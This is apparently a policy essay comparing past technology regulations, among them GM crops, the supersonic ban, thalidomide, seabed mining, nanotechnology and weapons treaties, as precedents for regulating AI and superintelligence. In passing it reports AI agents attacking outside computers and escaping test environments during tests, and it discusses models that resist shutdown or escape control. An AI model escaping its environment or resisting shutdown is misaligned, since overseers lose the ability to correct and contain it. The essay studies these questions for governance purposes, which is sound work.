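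Member states imposed this halt without a law. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and resumed approvals in May 2004, mostly for imports. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then political positions had become entrenched, and in 2015 the EU let individual countries ban cultivation, which more than half of them did. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, mostly in Spain.

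The feared harm to health has not appeared. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that foods from GM crops were less safe than other foods. Europe gave up some benefits. Park and colleagues calculated in 2011 that farmers in the EU could have earned between €443 million and €929 million more a year if they had been free to plant existing GM crops where they were useful. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim estimated in 2022 that higher yields from GM crops in Europe would prevent greenhouse gas emissions equal to 7.5% of those from EU farming.

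These estimates assume that the crops would do about as well in Europe as elsewhere, although the gains are largest where pests are worst. Even the higher figure for farm income is less than 0.3% of the value of European farm output. The loss of research may matter more, but it is harder to measure. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that too many Europeans rejected the technology.

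Europe could stop approving GM crops for five years without falling hopelessly behind, because a new one took more than a decade to reach farmers. A five-year halt in AI that ended today would have begun in May 2021, 18 months before the release of ChatGPT. Europeans could also watch what happened in American fields at little risk to themselves. Waiting and watching would not work with superintelligence, because a disaster in one country could also harm the countries that had waited.

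### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel record in *Advice and Dissent* that the US government already knew the booms were a problem when President Kennedy decided in 1963 to subsidise a supersonic airliner. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested public tolerance by having aircraft make up to eight booms a day over Oklahoma City. Angry residents ended the tests after six months, but the agency reported that the "overwhelming majority" felt they could learn to live with the noise.

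Congress cancelled the airliner's funding in March 1971, by 215 votes to 204 in the House. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the ban was aimed at sonic booms rather than speed itself. Researchers could not yet say what level of boom was acceptable, and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited to enforce a limit. The FAA expected that supersonic aircraft might one day fly without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed test flights so that manufacturers could show this.

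The ban remained in place for more than half a century. The FAA asked for information about supersonic noise in 1986, proposed limits for take-off and landing in 1990 and withdrew them in 1994 to do more research. In 2008 it said it would write a standard for booms once the aircraft were quieter, but few companies would design a quieter aircraft that they might never be allowed to fly over land.

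In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days. The agency published a proposal in July 2026, about seven months after his deadline. It would allow flight at any speed if the boom's pressure at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one-eighteenth of the strongest booms over Oklahoma City. The House has passed a bill that would require such a change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) noted that environmental and noise groups were preparing to oppose the FAA's proposal.

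Economists disagree about how much harm the ban did. Dourado and Hammond (2016) argue in *Make America Boom Again* that it was "probably" fatal to private supersonic aircraft. Without it, they argue, companies would have started by selling small business jets to rich customers, then used what they learned to build cheaper and quieter airliners, much as Tesla began with a sports car. Most business jets fly over land, so the ban blocked the easiest way to enter the market. In one survey, most operators put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero under the ban and 50% without it.

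American Heritage's *Why America Has No Concorde Jet* blames high fuel use and too few seats instead. Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, carried about 100 passengers and burned more fuel than a Boeing 747 that could hold 452. Dourado and Hammond accept that the ban was only one cause of Concorde's failure, so the main disagreement is about supersonic business jets, which nobody built. Several of the forecasts of demand for these jets came from companies that hoped to sell them. One of those companies, Aerion, closed in 2021 without building one.

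The FAA regulated speed because it could not yet regulate noise, just as legislators have regulated computing operations because they cannot yet measure danger. The speed limit would have applied even to quiet aircraft, while California's threshold of 10^26 operations misses capable models. Amodei wants an AI regulator modelled on the FAA, and this episode suggests that it should be required to replace its crude measures as better ones appear. The FAA's slowness did little harm, since only a few companies were interested and the public lost nothing it already had. An AI regulator would become irrelevant within a year or two if it took 50 years to update a threshold.

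### Thalidomide and US drug law

A West German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. By the time the company withdrew it in November 1961, the drug had caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide.

The United States largely escaped the harm caused by thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it after 60 days if the agency raised no objection. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the evidence for thalidomide inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete. Meanwhile, the company had sent samples to more than 1,000 American doctors, and officials later found 17 affected babies.

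Public horror over thalidomide led Congress to pass a stalled bill on the drug industry. The amendments of October 1962 required companies to prove through controlled trials that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA actively approved it. Congress had used the scandal to stop companies from selling drugs that did nothing, although thalidomide's main problem was its safety, which the old law already covered.

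Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied the amendments' effects in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and the size of the market to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the shortfall to the law. He found little sign that the new drugs that still appeared were better on average, and concluded that the amendments hurt patients about as much as a tax of 5 to 10% on their medicines.

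His critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that some of the missing drugs were no loss. The FDA reviewed products introduced before the amendments and found more than 1,000 of them ineffective. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has shown that FDA officials were already asking for evidence of effectiveness in the 1950s, so 1962 is not a clean dividing line.

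Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate the effect of the amendments from other causes by comparing the United States with Britain. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the causes of the British decline also explain a threefold fall in the United States, the amendments account for the remaining factor of two, which is a large effect but much smaller than the total. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had also tightened its drug rules after thalidomide.

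Congress eventually reduced the delays. By the late 1980s the FDA was taking more than two years on average to review a new drug. A 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, which forces it to review how the system is working.

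Drug approval is the usual model for licensing AI, but it depends on conditions that frontier AI does not meet. Researchers can give a drug to a few hundred volunteers and stop if it harms them, while OpenAI's agents attacked outside computers during a test. A drug also keeps the same formula after approval, whereas AI developers update their models continually, and a two-year review would outlast most of the models it examined. An AI regulator would have the advantage of overseeing a handful of frontier developers rather than hundreds of drug companies.

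### What the better outcomes had in common

The recombinant DNA guidelines and the Montreal Protocol are the clearest successes, and the regulation of leaded petrol is the clearest failure. The crop and supersonic rules prevented little harm that anyone can now identify, or were stricter than necessary, while the drug amendments did both good and harm. The table compares features that might explain these differences.

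| Case | Could officials revise the rule? | Regular review | Substitute | Number of developers | Measurable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Safer strains and experiments | Small field, one main funder | Partly |
| Ozone | Yes, by two-thirds vote | At least every four years | Within a few years | Few | Yes |
| Leaded petrol | No ban to revise | Proposed, not funded | Alcohol blends | One dominant company | Yes, but few outsiders looked |
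| GM crops | Only if enough countries agreed | No fixed date | Ordinary crops | Few | Not clearly |
| Supersonic flight | Yes, but they did not | No | Slower jets | Few | Yes |
| Drug approval | Partly | Every five years since 1992 | Older drugs, for some illnesses | Many | Birth defects yes, missing drugs no |

These are judgements, and six cases cannot separate the effects of five features. But the cases do weaken some popular explanations. Although having few companies made CFCs easier to regulate, it also helped the makers of leaded petrol control the research. Some kind of substitute existed in every case, but people did not always have a reason to switch. The legal power to revise a rule was not enough either, since the FAA could have replaced its speed limit at any time.

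Regular review fits the outcomes better. The two clear successes had it from the start, and the drug system improved after adopting it. In both successes, some people also wanted the reviews to change the rules. Biologists pressed NIH to loosen its guidelines, and atmospheric scientists gave diplomats reasons to tighten their rules. Europe's halt on GM crops had no fixed end date, and the governments behind it could win votes at home by keeping it.

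Reviewers can assess a rule more easily when it targets a specific harm, because they know what to check. The ozone panels could compare chlorine and ozone levels from one assessment to the next. European governments gave varying reasons for opposing GM crops, including health, wildlife, labelling and the power of American companies, so no single finding could satisfy them. A rule against "superintelligence" could run into the same problem. A rule against models that break out of their test environments would be easier to review, because officials can count escapes.

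Governments would have to review AI rules much more often than every four years. That interval was short enough for CFCs, which manufacturers had used since the 1930s. But if governments had reviewed AI rules when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the next review would have been in November 2026. By then, the rules would have described systems that no frontier developer was still building.

### What would have happened otherwise

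Every judgement above compares what happened with what would have happened under different rules, which nobody could observe. Dourado's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight*, published by the Center for Growth and Opportunity, says it is "quite possible" that without the ban people would now be crossing the world at supersonic speed. It is also quite possible that a few supersonic business jets would have sold badly and disturbed people on the ground with their noise.

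Scientists can best estimate what would have happened without a rule when they understand the physics. Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year, and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. But this compares acting in 1987 with never acting. If the Montreal talks had failed that year, governments would probably have tried again in 1988, when they knew what was causing the ozone hole. The value of acting early is the difference between acting in 1987 and acting in 1988, which must be far smaller than the value of acting at all. In other cases too, anyone who credits an early rule with preventing a disaster should ask whether a rule two or three years later would also have prevented it.

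A decision also cannot be judged by its outcome alone. The biologists of 1974 thought the danger was serious enough to check, not necessarily that it was likely. The finding that the organisms were harmless does not prove them wrong to pause, just as homeowners are not wrong to buy insurance if their houses never burn down. It does count in their favour that NIH loosened the guidelines step by step. Each step let scientists see whether weaker precautions caused accidents, and so provided some of the evidence that a permanent rule would have kept them from gathering. The supersonic ban produced almost no such evidence for 50 years.

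The choice of cases adds another bias. People remember leaded petrol and thalidomide because they were disasters, and Asilomar because scientists were proud of it. They forget warnings that governments sensibly ignored and rules that worked without attracting attention. For a fairer test, researchers could list every new technology that a national academy of science formally warned about between, say, 1950 and 1990. They would record when each government acted, and only then look up what happened. If countries that acted within five years usually did better than those that waited, that would be much stronger evidence for early rules than six famous cases.

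When countries regulate a technology at different times, researchers can compare the results, as Grabowski and colleagues did with drugs. They could do the same for AI in hiring or companion chatbots, but not for a superintelligence that escaped human control, because countries that had regulated early would suffer the same catastrophe as those that had waited.

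## Rules written for technologies that did not yet exist

Governments sometimes make rules for things that nobody can do yet. These rules are closer precedents for regulating superintelligence than the rules on CFCs or medicines, because the officials who wrote them had to rely on forecasts. Some officials misjudged when a technology would arrive, and others misjudged what people would later argue about.

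### Mining the deep seabed

Potato-sized lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the floor of the Pacific. In the 1960s many people expected companies to start collecting them soon. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should be the common heritage of mankind, so that rich countries could not take it for themselves. The CIA later paid for a large ship to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, and used seabed mining as the cover story. The ship, which was linked to the billionaire Howard Hughes, made the mining industry look close in 1974.

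Diplomats negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for nine years and adopted it in 1982. Part XI set out detailed rules for seabed mining. An applicant would have to propose two sites of similar value and let a new International Seabed Authority keep one. The Authority would run its own mining company, the Enterprise, and private miners would have to sell it their technology. A formula based on world nickel consumption limited seabed production to protect countries that mined on land.

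President Reagan refused to sign. Disagreement over Part XI was the main reason the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and other industrial countries rejected the whole Convention, according to a history by the International Seabed Authority (2022). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (1994) counted 61 ratifications, all but three of them by developing countries, and called the mining rules "dirigiste, bureaucratic and extremely costly". Most states followed the Convention's rules on shipping and territorial waters anyway, but the dispute over seabed mining, an industry that did not yet exist, had kept them from joining.

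By 1990 the UN Secretary-General acknowledged that the prospects for commercial mining had "receded into the next century". The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* describes the 15 meetings that followed. Negotiators identified nine problems and in 1994 adopted a second agreement, which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. It removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. On production, compensation and payments by miners, the negotiators decided that more detailed rules were neither necessary nor prudent, and agreed instead on general principles to apply once mining was imminent.

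They also took environmental protection off their list of problems because it was no longer controversial, but it is now the main controversy. By July 2026 more than 40 governments opposed mining in international waters or wanted a moratorium, according to *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group.

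Under the 1994 agreement, if a member state announces that a company intends to apply to mine, the Authority has two years to finish its regulations. After that, it must consider the application even without them. Nauru triggered this deadline in 2021, and it passed in July 2023 with the regulations unfinished. They were still unfinished in August 2026, with talks due to continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). The Authority has been working on its mining code since 2000 and has never authorised commercial mining. If a legislature gave an AI agency a deadline for writing rules, the agency could miss it too, unless the law also said what would happen in that case.

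The United States, which never joined the Convention, is using its own 1980 law to consider applications to mine in international waters. It has not yet licensed commercial mining there, although Mathlouthi (2026) writes in *The plume carries no flag* that it "has begun to license commercial recovery". Officials have certified an exploration application from The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and conservation groups sued over the certification in September (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A decision on the exploration licence and the permit to mine should come by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). The exploration leases that the Trump administration awarded in November cover American federal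 waters, which the Authority does not control. A company bid $6 million for 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

The Authority also faces a legal challenge from two contractors, both subsidiaries of The Metals Company. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls it the first contentious case to reach the tribunal chamber that the Convention set up for seabed disputes.

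Planning for a future regime can leave a gap in current law, as Mathlouthi describes. The London Convention of 1972, which restricts dumping at sea, excluded waste from seabed mining because its drafters assumed that other rules would cover it. A company mining under American law alone could exploit that gap, although Mathlouthi argues that customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution. Legislators could create a similar gap if they exempt frontier developers from ordinary laws because they expect a special AI treaty.

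The regime's detailed economic rules failed before anyone could use them. Its general principle and its institution have lasted for decades, but mainly because mining was unprofitable. If American officials grant the permit, governments will find out whether the regime can restrain a company that has a powerful country's permission to mine.

### Nanotechnology: the machine and the powder

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build products atom by atom, and a worst case, "grey goo", in which self-copying machines ran out of control and destroyed life on Earth. As Fisher and Mahajan recount in *Contradictory intent?* (2006), the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in 2000 that self-copying machines or superior AI might threaten human survival. Michael Crichton then wrote a thriller about out-of-control nanotechnology, and in 2003 Prince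 Charles's call for precaution put grey goo back in the news.

Meanwhile, companies were already selling sunscreens and other products that contained nanoparticles, which are less than about 100 nanometres across. A substance can behave differently at that size, and toxicologists could test whether it harmed cells or animals. The word "nanotechnology" therefore covered both these particles and machines that nobody could build. Nanotechnology is the closest precedent for the present argument over AI.

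The US *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) was mainly a spending law. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years, less than 1% of it for the Environmental Protection Agency. Fisher and Mahajan found that Congress wanted both to get products to market quickly and to let public concerns influence research while it was under way, and that these aims were hard to combine. Supporters of faster development used arguments now familiar from debates about AI. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had helped to found, told Congress that failing to develop nanotechnology would "amount to unilateral disarmament".

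The Act requires officials to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology in developing superintelligence, or "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". US Congress has amended the Act but never repealed it, and many of its provisions have no end date, although its spending authorisations ran out after 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The Act put the programme under the National Science and Technology Council, which played down superintelligence in 2016, so the requirement to consider a distant danger evidently gave officials little reason to prepare for it.

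Congress also ordered studies, and lobbyists cared about their wording. An early version of the bill would have had scientists study whether Drexler's kind of manufacturing was feasible. The final Act instead called for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves as they do when water freezes. The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reported that a spokesman for an industry group said scientists had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". However, the Act separately required a study of whether self-replicating machines needed safety standards.

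The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) easily answered the narrower question, because manufacturers were already using self-assembly to make materials and simple devices. The committee also chose to examine Drexler's idea, and explained why complicated objects were harder to make by self-assembly. Simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the chance of failure grows with the number of parts. If each part has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, an object with 1,000 parts will be flawless 99.9% of the time, but one with 10 million parts will be flawless only about once in 22,000 attempts.

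Living cells get round this problem by correcting errors, so the committee could not rule out more advanced machines. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, it said that nobody could reliably predict how well such machines would work, and it recommended experiments. This was a sensible answer to a speculative question, but it came three years after the politicians had chosen their policy.

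By then Drexler had changed his mind about grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario an "obsolete distraction", because factories would work better without self-copying machines and nobody would have a reason to build one. He worried more that governments would deliberately use advanced nanotechnology as a weapon. He thought fear of grey goo had led scientists to deny that his original ideas were possible, which made the threat of such weapons harder to discuss.

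In Britain the alarm helped draw attention to ordinary risks. After the controversy of 2003, the government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research on how nanoparticles affect health and the environment, and for rules to limit exposure. It discussed grey goo only in an annex. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaign group, thought the science minister had expected a reassuring report, and said the result vindicated the critics. This is evidence against the claim that speculative fears always distract from present harms.

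Governments were slow to act even on the measurable risk. In 2008, researchers found that some long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like damage in mice. The EU began requiring cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials in 2013, but its main chemicals law did not specifically require companies to supply safety data on nanomaterials until 2020.

The history of nanotechnology supports the case for regulating present AI first, because the self-copying machines never appeared and research on particles was useful anyway. But the comparison fits the AI debate of 2016 better than that of 2026. Hardly anyone was paying to build self-copying machines, and nobody had seen one cause even a small accident. AI companies, by contrast, are spending heavily on models that can improve their successors, and AI agents have already escaped from test environments.

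### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Around day 14 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. At the time, nobody could keep an embryo alive outside the body for much more than a week. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and about a dozen other countries adopted it as a law or guideline.

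The committee could have banned all embryo research or left each experiment to an ethics panel. It chose a limit in days because anyone could check it. Scientists could continue the work they already knew how to do, and the public had a promise that the research would not go much further.

The definition of an embryo caused more trouble than the number. The 1990 Act described embryos as the product of fertilisation, but scientists later made Dolly the sheep by putting the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg. In November 2001 a judge ruled that the Act did not cover human embryos made this way, and Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning in less than three weeks. Higher courts later decided that the Act had covered cloned embryos. Scientists can now also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells without fertilising an egg, which again raises the question of what the legal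 definition covers.

In 2016 two laboratories kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day limit. Researchers could now learn from studying embryos beyond it, perhaps about miscarriages and birth defects that begin in the third week. In 2021 the main international society of stem cell scientists removed research beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. In 2024 the British fertility regulator recommended a 28-day limit, which would require Parliament to change the law.

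For over 30 years, the limit hardly restricted research. When it did begin to restrict their work, scientists kept to it, but they also began asking for a new one. The capability limits proposed for AI would be harder to keep, because measuring a model's capabilities is harder than counting days.

### Bans on weapons and on Antarctic mining

The United States seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam from 1967 to 1972, hoping heavier rain would make enemy supply routes impassable. After the public found out, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a treaty against hostile changes to the environment, which countries began signing in 1977. The treaty bans hostile changes with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Its negotiators discussed artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which nobody knew how to make. Governments gave up little, because cloud seeding had been an unreliable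 weapon and the treaty allows peaceful uses.

Laser weapons were much closer to use. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one that could damage eyesight, and the US Army was developing its own. That October governments agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the Pentagon cancelled its most advanced project. Armies kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling people. Blinding lasers gave armies little that other weapons could not, and officers did not want their own troops to come home blind. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

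In 1988, after six years of talks, governments agreed on a convention that would have licensed companies to mine in Antarctica under strict conditions. No company was ready to mine there, since most of the continent lies under about two kilometres of ice. The next year two ships spilled oil in polar waters, one of them off Antarctica, and Australia and France refused to accept the convention. In 1991 governments instead signed a protocol that prohibits mining.

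Until 2048, the Antarctic mining ban can be changed only if every country with a vote on Antarctic affairs agrees. After that, a large majority can change it, but only if binding rules on mining are in force to replace it. The ban therefore doesn't expire in 2048, as many people believe. A government that wanted a temporary halt on superintelligence could copy this arrangement so that the halt would not lapse before a safety regime was ready. However, this would also make the halt hard to end, which is the outcome Bostrom fears.

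### Atomic energy

In 1933 the physicist Leó Szilárd realised that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy, although Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had just dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilárd did not know which element would work, but he patented the idea and asked the British government to keep it secret. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. Katja Grace studied Szilárd's campaign as an example of trying to prevent a danger years before others took it seriously.

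After German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, Szilárd asked other physicists not to publish their results. Several agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's laboratory in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published evidence that a chain reaction was possible. American physicists later kept more of their work secret, including the finding that pure graphite could help sustain a reaction. German physicists measured graphite wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy may have slowed them, but it probably did not decide the outcome, because Germany put far less effort into a bomb than the United States did.

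Szilárd wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler, and in 1939 he helped persuade President Roosevelt to take an interest in it. So his secrecy helped one side build nuclear weapons first, but did not prevent them.

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors. It would inspect all countries, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union proposed banning the weapons and destroying existing bombs first, then setting up controls. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet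 consent.

The bomb existed by then, so this is not strictly a rule for a future technology. But only one country had any bombs, and the arsenals of thousands that Baruch hoped to prevent did not exist. The plan was technically serious, and its main ideas came from a group that included Robert Oppenheimer. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and he was unlikely to accept inspectors and permanent inferiority while the Americans kept their bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The order of steps would be just as difficult in an AI treaty, because the country with the best models would have to decide whether to stop before or after its rivals opened their data centres to inspectors.

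### Whether early bans hold only when few people want the thing

These cases suggest that early bans last only when few people want what they forbid. Governments had little use for artificial tidal waves, blinding lasers or mines under Antarctic ice, but the great powers badly wanted atomic bombs.

An older ban supports this explanation because demand changed while it was in place. In 1899 many governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. An American delegate argued for the short term, saying that balloons were too inaccurate to be useful but might one day shorten wars. When the declaration came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft had begun to fly, and Germany, France, Russia, Japan and Italy did not sign. In 1911 an Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya.

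Demand alone does not explain which bans hold. Many people wanted CFCs, but the Montreal Protocol succeeded because companies could develop substitutes. Scientists wanted to study older embryos in 2016 but obeyed the 14-day limit because compliance was easy to check and they could have lost their licences for breaking it. A ban can also reduce demand, because armies stop paying for weapons they are not allowed to use. Judging demand by whether people broke the ban makes the argument circular.

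The simple version of the explanation is discouraging when applied to superintelligence, because President Trump treats it as a race to be won and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it. A ban that countries signed mainly to look responsible would probably fail, as the balloon declaration did.

But leaders want a superintelligence that they can control. Suppose a controlled one would benefit its owner by 100 and an uncontrolled one would harm every country by 400. If no rival is building one, a government would expect to gain from building one only if it thought the chance of control was above 80%. If it expects a rival to build one regardless, it will face much of the danger whatever it does, and building its own can look attractive even when the chance of control is far lower. So persuading leaders that superintelligence is dangerous would reduce demand for it only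 if they could also verify that their rivals had stopped. Baruch faced a harder problem in one respect, because governments knew that they could control an atomic bomb.

Another approach would be to follow the laser ban, which covered only a narrow category that hardly anyone valued and left useful lasers alone. Hardly anyone wants AI models that break out of their test environments or resist being switched off, so a ban on releasing them should be easier to keep than a ban on highly capable models. But a company could break this rule by accident, unlike an army using a laser designed to blind people. Fully automated AI research would be harder to ban, because companies want the faster progress it might bring. Existing AI could substitute for superintelligence, as new chemicals did for CFCs, but only for governments and companies that mainly want medical and economic benefits, not military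 superiority over a rival.

### The cases side by side

The table puts these cases in date order with the six technologies that already existed when governments regulated them.

| Case | What people knew | Type of rule | Revisable? | Demand for what it restricted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Balloons were too inaccurate to matter | Five-year ban | Expired unless renewed | Low, then high | Collapsed |
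| Leaded petrol, 1925 | Lead was poisonous, but effects of small doses were unclear | Brief halt, then sales resumed | No ban to revise | High | Decades of harm |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | One country had the bomb | Proposed international ownership | Never adopted | Very high | Arms race |
| Drug approval, 1962 | A disaster had just happened | Proof before sale | Partly, with reviews from 1992 | High | Better evidence, fewer or later drugs |
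| Supersonic flight, 1973 | Booms annoyed people, but no acceptable level was known | Speed limit over land | Yes, but unchanged for 50 years | Uncertain | Less noise, perhaps a lost industry |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Danger was plausible but untested | Pause, then guidelines | Yes | High among scientists | Harm never appeared, rules loosened |
| Weather as a weapon, 1977 | Only cloud seeding was possible | Treaty ban | By amendment | Low | Held |
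| Seabed mining, 1982 | Mining seemed close but was not | Detailed treaty regime | With difficulty | Low, now rising | Rewritten in 1994, now under strain |
| Embryo research, 1984–90 | Nobody could reach the limit | 14-day limit | By legislation | None, then growing | Held, now contested |
| Ozone layer, 1987 | Good theory, but cause of the hole unproven | Treaty limits | By two-thirds vote | High, with substitutes | Ozone recovering |
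| Antarctic mining, 1991 | No mine was practical | Treaty ban | By unanimity until 2048 | Low | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Early weapons existed | Treaty ban | By amendment | Low | Held |
| GM crops in Europe, 1999 | No proven harm to health | Informal halt | If enough countries agreed | Low among consumers | Few crops grown, little harm prevented |
| Nanotechnology, 2003–04 | Particles were measurable, self-copying machines were not | Research funding, later chemical rules | Yes | High for materials, almost none for self-copying machines | Machines never appeared, particle rules came slowly |

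The entries are judgements, and small changes in the choice of cases would change the pattern. The early bans on weather weapons, Antarctic mining, blinding lasers and research on older embryos all held. Without the balloon declaration, every early ban in the table that governments adopted would look like a success. Adding the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale, would make treaties look much less reliable. The table includes precedents both for banning superintelligence, such as blinding lasers, and for waiting, such as the seabed.

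The column on demand is the least reliable, because people who know that nobody built a weapon can easily conclude that nobody wanted it. Historians could instead measure demand by what governments and companies spent on each technology in the year before the ban, and do the same for proposals that failed.
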